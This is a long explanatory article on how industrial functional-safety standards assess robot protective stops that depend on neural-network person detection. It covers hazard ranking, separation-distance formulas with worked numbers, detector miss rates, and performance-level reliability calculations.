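# Safety functions that depend on neural perception: how industrial standards assess them

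## What a protective function does, and how neural networks came to be part of one

A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. In the safe state the machine cannot cause the harm in question, which for a robot or a press usually means standstill. In a protective stop, a typical safety function, a sensor detects that somebody has come too close to a moving machine, and the control system cuts power to the motors. For decades the sensor was a simple device, such as a switch on a gate or a row of light beams across an opening, and engineers could list the ways it might fail and estimate how often it would. Developers now also build protective stops on learned perception, in which a model trained on data, usually a neural network, has to find the person in a camera image. The standards for safety functions were developed around the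 simpler sensors, and how well their methods fit a trained network is unsettled. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German project prototyping such a system, describes the safety of AI components as an open issue and has asked certification bodies for their views.

### From hazard to safeguard

Eurostat counted around 300 fatal accidents at work involving machinery and equipment in 2021, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency. To prevent such accidents, designers start from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. It assumes that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later hurt someone if nobody takes measures against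 it.

ISO is revising the standard, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the new edition, lists a draft open for comment until September 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the order in which a designer must take measures. Inherently safe design comes first, such as a lighter or slower moving part or a gap too narrow for a hand. If that does not reduce the risk enough, the designer adds safeguards. Warnings, training and instructions come last and may not replace the other two. ISO uses this order because features built into the machine tend to stay effective, while experience shows that even well-designed safeguards can fail and that people defeat them and do not always follow instructions.

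A safeguard is either a guard, which is a physical barrier, or a protective device, which is any other kind of safeguard, including equipment that senses people. The choice depends mostly on how often people need access to the machine. ISO's draft prescribes a fixed guard where operators need no access during normal running, because a fixed guard is simple. The more often people need access, the more likely someone is to remove the guard and not put it back, and the designer then has to use a gate with an interlock (a switch that stops the machine when the gate opens) or sensing equipment. Sensing equipment may not be enough by itself on a machine that throws out parts, because it cannot block them, or on one that cannot stop mid-cycle or takes a long or erratic time to stop.

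Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, trace the term to IEC 61508, the basic standard on the subject for all industries. CENELEC's *CLC IEC/TR 61508-0:2019* (2019), an introduction to that standard, ties functional safety to a system "operating correctly in response to inputs". On this account, a light curtain's protection is entirely functional safety, while a fence bolted to the floor provides none because it has no inputs. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, treats functional safety as one method among several and puts inherently safe design ahead of it.

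### Detection, decision, reaction

A demand is any occasion on which a safety function has to act. For example, a person walking into a robot's working area places a demand on the protective stop, which has to complete three stages to meet it. ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard for safety-related control systems, treats these stages as one chain. *ISO 13849-1:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, defines the safety-related part of a control system as running from a safety-related input to a safety-related output.

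A light curtain across the open side of a press is part of a protective function with three stages: detection, decision and reaction. A column of emitters sends infrared beams to a column of receivers, and an arm reaching through interrupts one or more of them. A logic unit receives the signal and checks it against conditions the designer has set, such as whether the press is in a dangerous part of its stroke. To stop the press, relays or valves cut the energy and a brake brings the ram to rest. ISO's draft recommends stopping by removing voltage or fluid pressure, not by applying it, so that a severed cable tends to have the same effect as a stop command. The stop command persists after the arm withdraws, until someone deliberately restarts the machine from a place outside the danger zone with a view into it.

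Even a perfect sensor cannot protect anyone if a worn brake stops the machine too late, so ISO 13849-1 grades the protective function as a whole. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, with e the most dependable.

Two kinds of failure can break the chain. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, distinguishes physical faults, such as wear that causes failures at random times, from faults that people introduce when they specify and design a system. A relay contact that welds shut after some years of switching is a random hardware failure. A manufacturer with enough relays in service can estimate how often this happens, but nobody can predict the day a particular relay will fail. A systematic failure is built in at the design stage. If an engineer programs the danger zone 20 centimetres too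 small, the machine will, from its first day in use, fail to stop whenever a person stands in those 20 centimetres, though it will still stop for people in the rest of the zone.

The older vocabulary fits the second kind poorly. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform its function, and a note excludes items consisting only of software, which does not wear out. ISO's draft now describes failure as a loss of ability to perform as required, and includes deficiencies in specification and design, as well as breakage, among the causes of faults.

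### Why factories want the fences gone

*Freed From Fences*, by Ostermann, Huelke and Kahl, dates the first use of an industrial robot to 1961, at General Motors, and the first fatal accident to 1979. By the end of 2011 more than 1.1 million robots were in use, most of them behind rigid fences. A fence protects people well as long as the robot does the same job all day and nobody needs to go near it.

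In much current production, however, people enter to load parts, clear jams and change tools, automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which are driverless carts, carry material between stations, and the layout changes because production runs are small. Fraunhofer IKS says that fences, light barriers and reduced robot speeds raise costs and reduce flexibility. The trade-press article *Using 2D and 3D sensing technologies to safeguard machines* recommends light grids, laser scanners, cameras or pressure-sensitive mats instead of fixed barriers for cells that people or material enter often. Fences are not an option for mobile robots, because the danger zone moves with the machine.

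Ordinary sensing equipment solves only part of this problem. A light curtain reacts to any opaque object, so it stops the robot for a cart just as it does for a person. In the PROTECT cell, the arm is meant to keep working at full speed when a cart arrives, slow down when a person enters an outer zone, and stop when a person enters the inner one. This requires a sensor that can distinguish people from carts, but such a sensor can also misclassify a person as a cart, an error that a light curtain cannot make.

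Existing methods have a second drawback. According to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), the approaches that can currently be certified assume at every moment that the person might make the worst possible movement, and they restrict which sensors a designer may use. As a result, a robot slows down even for people who are standing still with their backs to it. Cameras that track a person's posture and software that predicts their next movement are meant to recover the lost time.

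### What a fence, a light curtain and a neural detector each fail to do

A fence protects people by blocking their way to a hazard, without having to detect them. It can fail because someone has removed a panel, which anyone walking past can see, or because the designer placed it so close to the hazard that someone can reach over it.

A light curtain detects one physical event, the interruption of light. It cannot recognize a person and does not need to. It fails when a beam is interrupted and the output does not change, perhaps because a component has broken, or when the person never crosses a beam. Reflecting surfaces, sunlight and dirt in the air can also impair it, and ISO's draft tells designers to allow for them. A device with a camera can work on the same principle, detecting that something is in the way without identifying it. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Versatile Machine-Guarding*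 (2012) describes a sensor, released by Rockwell Automation that year, that pointed a camera at a fixed background pattern and reacted when an object covered part of it. The system in Fraunhofer IFF's *Technologies in Robotic Systems* projects lines of light onto the floor and uses cameras to detect a break in them.

A neural person detector has a harder task. It must infer that somebody is there from the overall pattern of brightness and colour values in a camera image, because no single value shows this. Engineers train the network on example images rather than writing the rule themselves. People mark every person in these images with a labelled box, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step until the boxes it produces lie close to the marked ones. Given a new image, the trained network outputs boxes, typically each with a label and a score between 0 and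 1, and the designer chooses the score above which a box counts as a person. Some networks output more, such as the one in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, which estimates the person's pose and how uncertain that estimate is.

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, the white paper that accompanies PROTECT, that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, and nobody can write one for what a human being looks like. The training data then serve as the specification, so anything missing from the data is also missing from the specification. Most image collections show people standing or walking upright, in ordinary clothes.

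The errors Kurzidem and colleagues found follow from that. Their detector had trouble with people partly hidden behind a box they were carrying, people in unusual postures, such as bending to tie a shoe, and people whose clothing changed their outline, such as a fire protection suit. It missed about a quarter of the people marked in the 2,520 test images (1,897 of 7,532). They had deliberately filled the test set with hard cases, so this figure does not estimate how often the detector would overlook someone on a normal shift. These errors occurred even though no component was broken. The cameras recorded the scene and the computer ran the program correctly, but the output was wrong, and it would probably be wrong again for the next person who bent down in the same way.

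### Misses and false alarms

In machine learning, failing to report a person is a false negative, and reporting an object as a person is a false positive. For a safety function, it is more useful to count demands, the occasions when the function has to act. A miss is a demand on which the detector fails to report a person in time for the machine to stop. A false negative in a single image is not yet a miss if the next image, a fraction of a second later, still leaves time to stop, but ten false negatives in a row may well be one.

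A miss can injure or kill someone, while a false alarm stops the arm unnecessarily and loses the factory some seconds of production, or minutes if someone has to walk over and restart it. The designer should therefore set a low threshold score and accept more false alarms, but only up to a point, because false alarms also affect safety. ISO's draft requires safeguards to interfere with work as little as possible, so that nobody has a reason to defeat them, and cautions that unreliable safeguards encourage people to do so. Somebody will eventually switch off a detector that stops the line every few minutes. The same draft now lists both AI error rates, when they exceed an acceptable limit, among the causes of hazardous machine behaviour.

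### Sensors that measure and sensors that classify

Many newer protective systems work in three dimensions, which does not necessarily require learning. A time-of-flight camera locates every visible point in a scene by measuring how long light takes to travel out and back. MMTLab's *Vision and safety for collaborative robotics* (2018) describes two such cameras watching a robot cell from the safety cage. Distance alone can let a robot keep working with a person nearby. In an example from The Robot Report, a person's legs appear a few metres from the robot, and it can carry on until that person stretches out an arm towards it. The product in Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) stops a robot when "someone or something" gets too close, which requires measuring distance but not identifying the object.

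Learning is used when a system has to identify what it has measured. *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data* (Basile, Sprute and colleagues, 2026) uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to recognise unauthorised people in industrial halls, partly because deep learning on camera images is sensitive to lighting and often intrudes on privacy. The software has to infer from the measured distances that a cluster of points is a person, and that inference can be wrong even when every distance is correct. The same camera or scanner can therefore serve a function that only needs measurements or one that also has to identify what was measured.

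### An example cell

The following cell is illustrative. It describes no real installation, and its numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy.

A robot arm works in an unfenced cell, and its tip moves at 1.0 metre per second. Ceiling cameras deliver 10 frames a second, and a neural person detector examines every frame. When it reports a person in the cell, the control system stops the arm. People enter 20 times an hour to deliver or collect parts, and the risk assessment requires PL d, the second highest of the five levels. The layout resembles the laboratory cell of Kurzidem and colleagues, who aimed for the lower PL b.

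The tip of the arm travels 10 centimetres in the tenth of a second between frames. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the limit that the Fraunhofer team assumes for its own cell, covers 16 centimetres in that time. Each camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, while the safety function faces an average of only 20 demands. If the detector falsely reported a person in one frame out of 10,000, and every such report stopped the arm, each camera would cause three or four needless stops an hour. A designer can prevent most of these by requiring a second or third frame to confirm the report, but the arm and the person can come up to 26 centimetres closer together during each extra frame.

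## How speed and separation monitoring turns perception into a stopping distance

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops a robot so that it is at a standstill before a person can reach it. Person and robot may move in the same space at the same time, without a fence, as long as the gap between them stays above the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. A press with a light curtain also needs such a distance, but an engineer calculates it once and bolts the curtain in place. In an unfenced cell, the control system compares the actual gap with the required one many times a second. The required gap depends partly on how quickly and precisely the sensor detects people.

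Speed and separation monitoring was first done without neural networks. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (2012), Szabo, Shackleford, Marvel, Norcross and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used laser scanners to measure where people were and how fast they moved. Their system used these measurements and the robot's reported position and speed to calculate the safe distance, then sent the robot a stop or restart command. The scanners responded to any moving object, so the system did not have to recognise people. The team took the equation for this distance from a draft technical specification, which ISO published in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066.

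### Six distances added together

ISO/TS 15066 calculates the protective separation distance S as a sum of six terms:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of the robot cell standard ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of the specification's requirements and has a binding annex on this distance.

Sh is the distance the person covers from the moment the sensor could first detect them until the robot stops. Sr is the distance the robot covers while the sensor and control system react, and Ss is its braking distance. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can get past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor responds. Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

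Lettera, Costa and Callegari (2025), in *A Hybrid Architecture for Safe Human–Robot Industrial Tasks*, write out the sum for constant speeds. They multiply the person's speed by the reaction time plus the stopping time, because the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped. They multiply the robot's speed by the reaction time alone, because a separate term covers braking. The sum assumes that the person and the robot head straight for each other throughout.

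In the example cell, the arm moves at 1.0 metre per second and the person walks at 1.6. Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop once the brakes act. The table gives the result for two reaction times.

| Term | Calculation | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | 1.6 m/s × (reaction time + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Sr | 1.0 m/s × reaction time | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
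| Ss | braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | assumed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Zd | assumed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Zr | assumed | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| **S** | **sum** | **1.21 m** | **1.73 m** |

The person's walking makes up more than half of the 1.21 metres. A slower reaction adds half a metre to the distance even with the same brakes, and every further frame of delay adds 0.26 metres.

S shrinks when the robot slows down. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking force, the arm stops in half the time and a quarter of the distance, and S falls from 1.21 metres to about 0.81. A controller can therefore slow the arm as somebody approaches and stop it only if they keep coming. According to Lettera and colleagues, the robot may also resume by itself once the person has moved away. Both the stop and the restart then depend on the detector. It must keep detecting a person who stands still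 beside the arm, because the control system cannot tell whether an undetected person has left or the detector has lost them.

Some developers replace the assumed walking speed with an estimate of how the person is moving. Lettera and colleagues do this with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next position and speed from a series of noisy measurements. For somebody standing still in the example cell, Sh would drop to zero and S to 0.57 metres. But that person can set off at any moment, and at full walking pace would cover up to 0.64 metres before the arm stopped, so the safety of the shorter distance depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

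### How fast people approach

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, an explainer from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives 2.0 metres per second for arms and hands and 1.6 for walking. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than half a metre, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but the distance must still be at least half a metre. The distance in the example cell is well above that minimum.

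Neither value covers every person or movement. The 2024 ISO edition excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the example's 0.4-second reaction and stopping time, almost twice the 0.64 metres in the table.

ISO justifies the speeds by citing long practical experience. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella body of the German statutory accident insurers, traces them partly to old studies, done mainly at workstations such as presses, where people insert parts by hand. The insurers' research institute, IFA, therefore tested the speeds in a simulated robot cell, where twenty people worked at a real turntable next to a virtual robot. They could not see the robot's three-dimensional detection zone. Each person completed two runs of 20 work cycles while a tracking system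 recorded their movements, and the recordings confirmed both speeds. IFA first published the experiment in 2012 as a pilot study. It covered ordinary assembly work, so it cannot show how fast people move when they trip or lunge after a falling part.

People in the experiment also treated the invisible boundary differently. According to DGUV, cautious workers keep extra distance from the zone, while others take the shortest route and accept a violation if it reduces output only slightly. Participants entered a spherical zone less often than a box-shaped one, whose corners stuck out into their path. A warning zone in front of the detection zone reduced violations. Lines on the floor seemed to give people little idea of where the zone was at chest height. The layout of a cell therefore affects how often its detector has to respond.

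### How far a hand gets before the sensor responds

For a light curtain, the intrusion distance C depends on the spacing of the beams. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) quotes the ISO 13855 rule as C = 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the diameter in millimetres of the thinnest test rod the curtain reliably detects. If d is 14 millimetres, C is zero. With wider gaps, C is larger because a hand can slip some way between the beams. When d is 39 millimetres, C is the 0.20 metres assumed in the example.

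Most camera systems would need a larger value of C. DGUV applies the 2024 rules to a camera or 3D laser scanner mounted above a robot. A device that can detect objects as small as 55 millimetres responds by the time a person's elbow reaches the detection zone, so C is 388 millimetres, the length of a forearm and outstretched hand. If the smallest detectable object is 70 millimetres, the device cannot reliably detect an arm, so C is 850 millimetres, the length of a whole outstretched arm. With C at 850 millimetres, the distance in the example cell grows from 1.21 to 1.86 metres, or from 1.73 to 2.38 metres with the slower reaction.

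DGUV's example assumes an overall response time of 0.3 seconds, during which the person walks 480 millimetres. It adds C, 50 millimetres for position error, and the size of the smallest detectable object, because a body part may have to be completely inside the zone before the device responds. The separation distance is 973 millimetres for the 55-millimetre device, 1,450 for the 70-millimetre device and 1,580 for one that detects only objects of 200 millimetres or larger. The sum leaves out the robot's movement because DGUV measures from the edge of the area the arm can reach, not from the arm itself.

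ISO 10218-2 still refers to the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which did not cover the range from 40 to 55 millimetres, where DGUV finds the only large saving in distance. The current edition covers that range, calls C the reaching distance and adds rules for machines that move. Pilz gives the extra term for moving machines as the machine's starting speed times the overall response time, minus the distance saved by braking, plus any distance the machine could gain by accelerating before the control system reacts. For an arm at constant speed in the example cell, this term is 0.25 metres, the same as Sr and Ss together.

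It is unclear what d should be for a learned detector. ISO defines detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone, and the test piece for whole-body detection is 200 millimetres across. A laser scanner responds to any solid object of that size. There is no reason to expect a network trained to find people to report a plain cylinder, and if it did, that would reveal little about how it responds to an arm. In the standard's scope, ISO lists camera devices that use either a reference pattern or stereo vision, but does not name learned detectors. To set C for a learned detector, a designer would have to find out how much of a person must be in view before the network reports them, and that amount may differ for an arm, a leg and a bent back.

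### Where the delay comes from

The reaction time in the formula has to be the worst case. According to Pilz, the designer of a new machine can measure the overall response time and use the longest of ten measurements, or add up the response time of the control system, the stopping time of the machine and a tolerance. Ten measurements may be enough for a brake, whose stopping time varies little, but would probably miss a delay that occurs once an hour in a computer running a neural network. The US robotics trade association RIA has been working on a technical report with test methods for validating separation distances, including how to measure the speeds and positions of robots and obstacles.

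A camera adds waiting time before any computation starts. If somebody steps into view just after the camera takes an image, the system cannot detect them until the next image, which comes 0.1 seconds later in the example cell. This wait can use up the entire 0.1-second reaction time, leaving no time for the network to run. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds is more realistic. It allows one frame interval for waiting, one for the network and the control system, and one for a second image to confirm the first.

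Bricher and Müller measured such delays with a light bulb. The robot controller switched the bulb on in view of the camera, and they timed how long the robot then took to slow to its permitted speed. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing steps then had to run twice. For each network, they used the longest delay recorded in 300 seconds of measurement. They note that a real safety function would need further margins for hardware faults and for jitter, which is variation in how long messages take to travel between computers.

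Jitter increases the required separation distance because the formula uses the longest delay, not the average. If the detector in the example cell normally answers within 0.1 seconds but occasionally needs 0.5, the designer must enter 0.5, which increases the distance to 2.25 metres at all times. Alternatively, the control system can stop the arm whenever no result arrives by a fixed deadline. Rare delays then reduce production time instead of taking up floor space. The deadline also covers frames dropped by the camera or network.

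A deadline does not help when the network processes an image on time but fails to detect the person in it, because the control system then receives a report that the cell is empty. If the network detects the person one frame later, the error has the same effect on the gap as a dropped frame, 0.26 metres. The designer can allow for a few such errors in a row by entering a longer reaction time, but has to decide how many.

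### Position errors and hidden people

If the camera places a person 10 centimetres farther from the arm than they are, the person is 10 centimetres too close when the arm starts to brake. The designer adds Zd to make up for this error. The size of Zd depends heavily on the sensor. Lettera and colleagues use 12 infrared cameras to track reflective markers on the workers' gloves. Their system is accurate to 0.2 millimetres, so Zd is almost zero, but it protects only people who wear the gloves.

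An obstacle can hide a person from the camera until they are closer to the arm than the required distance, even when the formula gives that distance correctly. Somebody who steps out from behind a stack of crates 0.8 metres from the arm is already inside the required 1.21 metres in the first image that shows them. More cameras reduce the problem, but even with 12, Lettera and colleagues expect to lose track of people temporarily when every view is blocked.

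Designers can also treat the hidden space as a hazard. DGUV surrounds the robot with a cylindrical detection zone and adds a cone between the top of the cylinder and the sensor above it. The robot stops if anything enters the cone, because a large object there would hide the space below. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues in the NIST group (2012) extended a tracking system with several laser scanners so that it also monitored occlusion.

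People can also crawl under a detection zone, because it has to end some way above the floor to keep the sensor from treating the floor as an obstacle. IFA had 43 pupils aged 14 and over try to crawl under an invisible zone. With 300 millimetres of clearance, the most that the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 allowed, 41 of them succeeded, and with 200 millimetres only one did. The 2024 edition accepts 300 millimetres only if the risk assessment shows that this is sufficient. A crawling person moves at 0.4 metres per second or less, but this low speed only delays contact if the sensor does not detect the person.

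### Four neural networks in the same cell

Bricher and Müller applied this calculation to neural networks term by term. They mounted a colour and depth camera over a cell in which a KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs beside it. When the gap falls below the required distance, their controller slows the arm instead of stopping it. The reduced speed keeps any collision within the force and pressure limits of ISO/TS 15066. From force measurements for their own task, they set this speed at 50 millimetres per second if the head is the nearest part of the body, 100 for a hand and 200 for a thigh. A network that can identify body parts therefore lets the arm move faster near a thigh than near a head.

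The researchers compared four networks with different types of output. To measure position errors, they attached markers to one person and used a motion capture system to record that person standing, sitting, moving about, gesturing and lifting a box, at distances of up to 6 metres from the camera.

| Output of the network | Longest latency | Person's travel in that time | Largest position error along one axis | Mean time for the task |
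|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.77 m | 24.84 s |
| Outline of the person | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.42 m | 25.60 s |
| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.81 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.78 s |

The most precise network was also the slowest, and its longer delay outweighed its smaller position error several times over. It still gave the shortest task time, almost the same as with the network that locates joints. The task took 26.98 seconds with a conventional safety laser scanner and 35.08 seconds with no sensing, because the arm then always had to move at its lowest speed. With the best network, the task took over 15% less time than with the scanner.

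Much of this saving depends on how Bricher and Müller filled in the formula. They attribute the scanner's longer times to its large intrusion distance, C, and set C to zero for their own system because each camera pixel covers less than 14 millimetres at a distance of 4 metres. But a network needs more than one pixel to detect a person. For Sr they count only the 3 milliseconds needed to query the robot's joint angles, which gives 5 millimetres. Lettera and colleagues' version of the formula multiplies the robot's speed by the whole reaction time. An arm heading for the person at its full 1.6 metres per second could cover up to 0.49 metres during the shortest latency in the table and up to 1.30 metres during the longest, though somewhat less in practice because it slows down towards the end. If C and Sr were counted in full, the required distances would be much longer and the arm would spend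 more time at low speed.

For the two networks that find only the whole body, Bricher and Müller compared the nearest point of the body with the nearest marker. These may be in different places, which inflates the position error. But they calculated all their error bounds from averages and standard deviations rather than the worst values they recorded, which makes the bounds too low. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one measurement in six would exceed the average by more than one standard deviation.

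Some individual results were far worse than the summary figures, including those for an outstretched arm, the part of the body most likely to reach the robot first. When the person sat 5.5 metres from the camera with arms stretched out, the network that outlines body parts missed the left forearm in 41% of the samples. When it did detect the forearm, it misplaced it by 0.94 metres on average along one axis.

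Bricher and Müller describe their framework as "not a certified or deployable safety system". They tested it with one person and one task, repeated the task ten times for each method, and did no formal statistical testing. They want further work on robustness, fail-safe behaviour, and cross-checking between several cameras before anybody uses such a system in production.

### The person who never appears in the formula

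They also report that the recognition method they investigated does not find a human body at all in certain poses. The bounding-box network gave no usable result in 7% of the samples in which the person lifted a box 3.5 metres from the camera. The Fraunhofer researchers' detector had the same weakness.

The formula has no term for such failures. Each of its six distances assumes that the sensor will respond, and allows only for delay and imprecision. If the detector never reports a person, the reaction time has no upper limit and no distance is long enough. In the example cell, the gap closes by 2.6 metres during ten consecutive missed frames, which is more than the 1.73 metres that the designer provided. The formula also assumes that a stationary robot is safe, which is not true of every machine.

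A longer distance gives the network more images in which to detect the person. This helps if the errors are brief and unrelated, as when a passing reflection spoils a single frame, but it helps little if the person stays bent over a box for two seconds, because the network then receives 20 almost identical images and will probably make the same mistake in most of them. S does not depend on how often a detector misses somebody altogether. Two detectors with the same latency and position error lead to the same 1.73 metres, even if one misses one visitor in a hundred and the other misses none.

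## What an integrity level counts, and where a missed person fits

The separation distance doesn't account for how often a detector misses a person altogether, so integrity levels are a natural place to count those misses. Every safety function on a machine needs such a level, called a performance level (PL) under ISO 13849-1 and a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508 and the standards that follow it. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, and overlooking a person looks like a dangerous failure. But engineers developed the methods for calculating a level with relays, valves and processors in mind, which fail by breaking, whereas a network can overlook someone when nothing in it has broken.

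### How a designer finds the required level

The required performance level (PL) depends on the hazard, not on the equipment. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), IFA's guide to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, describes how a designer sets the level for each safety function. An injury that would normally heal leads to PL a, b or c, and a permanent or fatal one leads to PL c, d or e. Within each range, the requirement rises one step if people are exposed to the hazard often or for long, meaning more than once every 15 minutes or for more than a twentieth of the operating time. It also rises one step if they would have little chance of noticing the danger and getting out of the way.

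In the example cell, the arm could kill someone, and people enter every three minutes on average. The arm moves at 1.0 metre per second, so a person who sees it coming has a fair chance of stepping back, and the result is PL d. If a wall behind them left no room to step back, the result would be PL e. Hauke and colleagues arrive at PL e for a paper-cutting guillotine, whose knife drops too fast for the operator to pull a hand away. When judging the chance of escape, the designer may not rely on the control system, because it may have failed.

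A designer may lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, for example because comparable machines have a good accident record. The new machine must still reach at least the level of those machines, since their good record may be due to their safeguards. A designer has hardly any comparable machines to cite for a stop that depends on a neural network.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required PL d and a structure that tolerates any single fault for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition largely drops this blanket rule. An annex now lists almost every conceivable safety function with a default level, such as PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop and PL c or SIL 1 for an emergency stop. A designer who departs from the default has to carry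 out a more extensive risk assessment. In SICK's *Interview on the new robot standard ISO 10218* (2025), an engineer at the sensor maker says the standard provides tables of limit values for this assessment, covering severity, exposure, probability and avoidability. The new edition also creates a class of very weak robots, which usually need only PL b.

A neural detector that triggers a protective stop on an ordinary industrial robot has to meet PL d unless the designer can justify a lower performance level.

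### What each level allows

Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table converts the bands into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
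| c | 1 | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, which the machinery standards do not use. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the machine from stopping when it has to. A fault that stops the arm unnecessarily counts as safe, even though it interrupts production.

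The limits apply to one safety function on one machine. If a manufacturer sold 1,000 robots that only just met PL d, a protective stop would fail somewhere in the fleet about once every 1,000 hours (six weeks) of continuous operation.

### What goes into the calculation

Designers may estimate PFH by any recognised method. ISO 13849-1 offers a simplified one, in which they look up the value using four inputs: the category, the mean time to dangerous failure, the diagnostic coverage and a score for common-cause failures.

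The category describes the structure of the control system. In categories B and 1, a single channel runs from the sensor to the part that cuts the power, and one fault can disable it. Category 1 improves on category B only by using well-tried parts. Category 2 adds automatic tests, though a fault between two tests can still disable the function. Systems in categories 3 and 4 must keep working after any single fault, which usually takes two channels, and in category 4 they must also keep working when undetected faults accumulate. The highest level a designer can reach is PL b with category B, PL c with category 1, PL d with category 2 and PL e with categories 3 and 4. Microprocessors do not generally count as well-tried parts, so a single computer without automatic tests cannot get beyond PL b, whatever software it runs.

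The mean time to dangerous failure measures how reliable the parts are. It is the inverse of the dangerous failure rate, and a channel's rate is the sum of its parts' rates. A channel with a sensor rated at 150 years, a logic unit at 300 and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) at 100 has a mean time of 50 years, because 1/150 + 1/300 + 1/100 = 1/50. The mean time is a statistical average, not a guaranteed lifetime. Where the data do not separate dangerous from safe failures, designers assume that half are dangerous.

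ISO 13849-1 caps the mean time to dangerous failure at 100 years per channel, or 2,500 in category 4, so that reliable parts alone are not enough to reach a high performance level. A single channel at the 100-year cap averages about 1.14 dangerous failures per million hours, slightly too many for PL d. This matches the PL c limit for category 1.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic checks detect.

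The common-cause score matters wherever a second channel or a test device is supposed to catch a failure in the first channel, because a single cause could defeat both. ISO 13849-1 lists eight countermeasures worth 100 points together and requires at least 65. For example, protection against electromagnetic interference or contamination earns 25 points, and physical separation of the signal paths earns 15. Hauke and colleagues explain that the standard takes a score of 65 to mean that 2% of a channel's dangerous failures affect both channels, whereas at 10% the second channel would be almost worthless.

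Only 20 of the 100 points are for diversity, meaning channels that differ in technology, design or physical principle, so a designer can pass without it. Two identical computers in separate, well-shielded cabinets could reach 65 points while running the same network on similar images, and both would fail to detect the same person bending over a box.

The simplified method also assumes that failure rates stay constant over a working life of 20 years. In 2026 ISO published a technical report, ISO/TR 13849-3, for designers who prefer to calculate PFH with Markov models. These models describe how a system moves from working to failed states. They also assume constant failure rates, and users have to check that this assumption suits their system.

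### A conventional stop, added up

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of reference figures from Siemens for an emergency stop. The figures are in dangerous failures per billion hours, calculated under ISO 13849-1 and under IEC 62061, the machinery standard that uses SILs.

| Stage | Equipment | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
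|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | emergency-stop button | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Evaluation | safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| **Total** | | **7.35** | **12.4** |

The dangerous failure rates of the stages are summed because a failure at any stage disables the whole function. Within the evaluation stage, the controller and the output module each contribute 2 failures per billion hours, and the input module contributes 1. The total of 7.35 per billion hours is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years, which is better than PL e requires.

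The two standards' results for the same pair of contactors differ by a factor of five. A PFH estimate therefore depends partly on the conventions used to calculate it, though both totals here are low enough for the highest machinery level.

The detection element in this chain is a button that a person presses after noticing danger. The 0.91 covers contacts that fail to open, not the chance that nobody notices the danger in time. In a cell with a neural detector, the machine has to detect the danger itself. A designer could add estimated failure rates for the camera and the computer to the table and still get an excellent total, because the table has no row for failing to detect a danger when the hardware is working.

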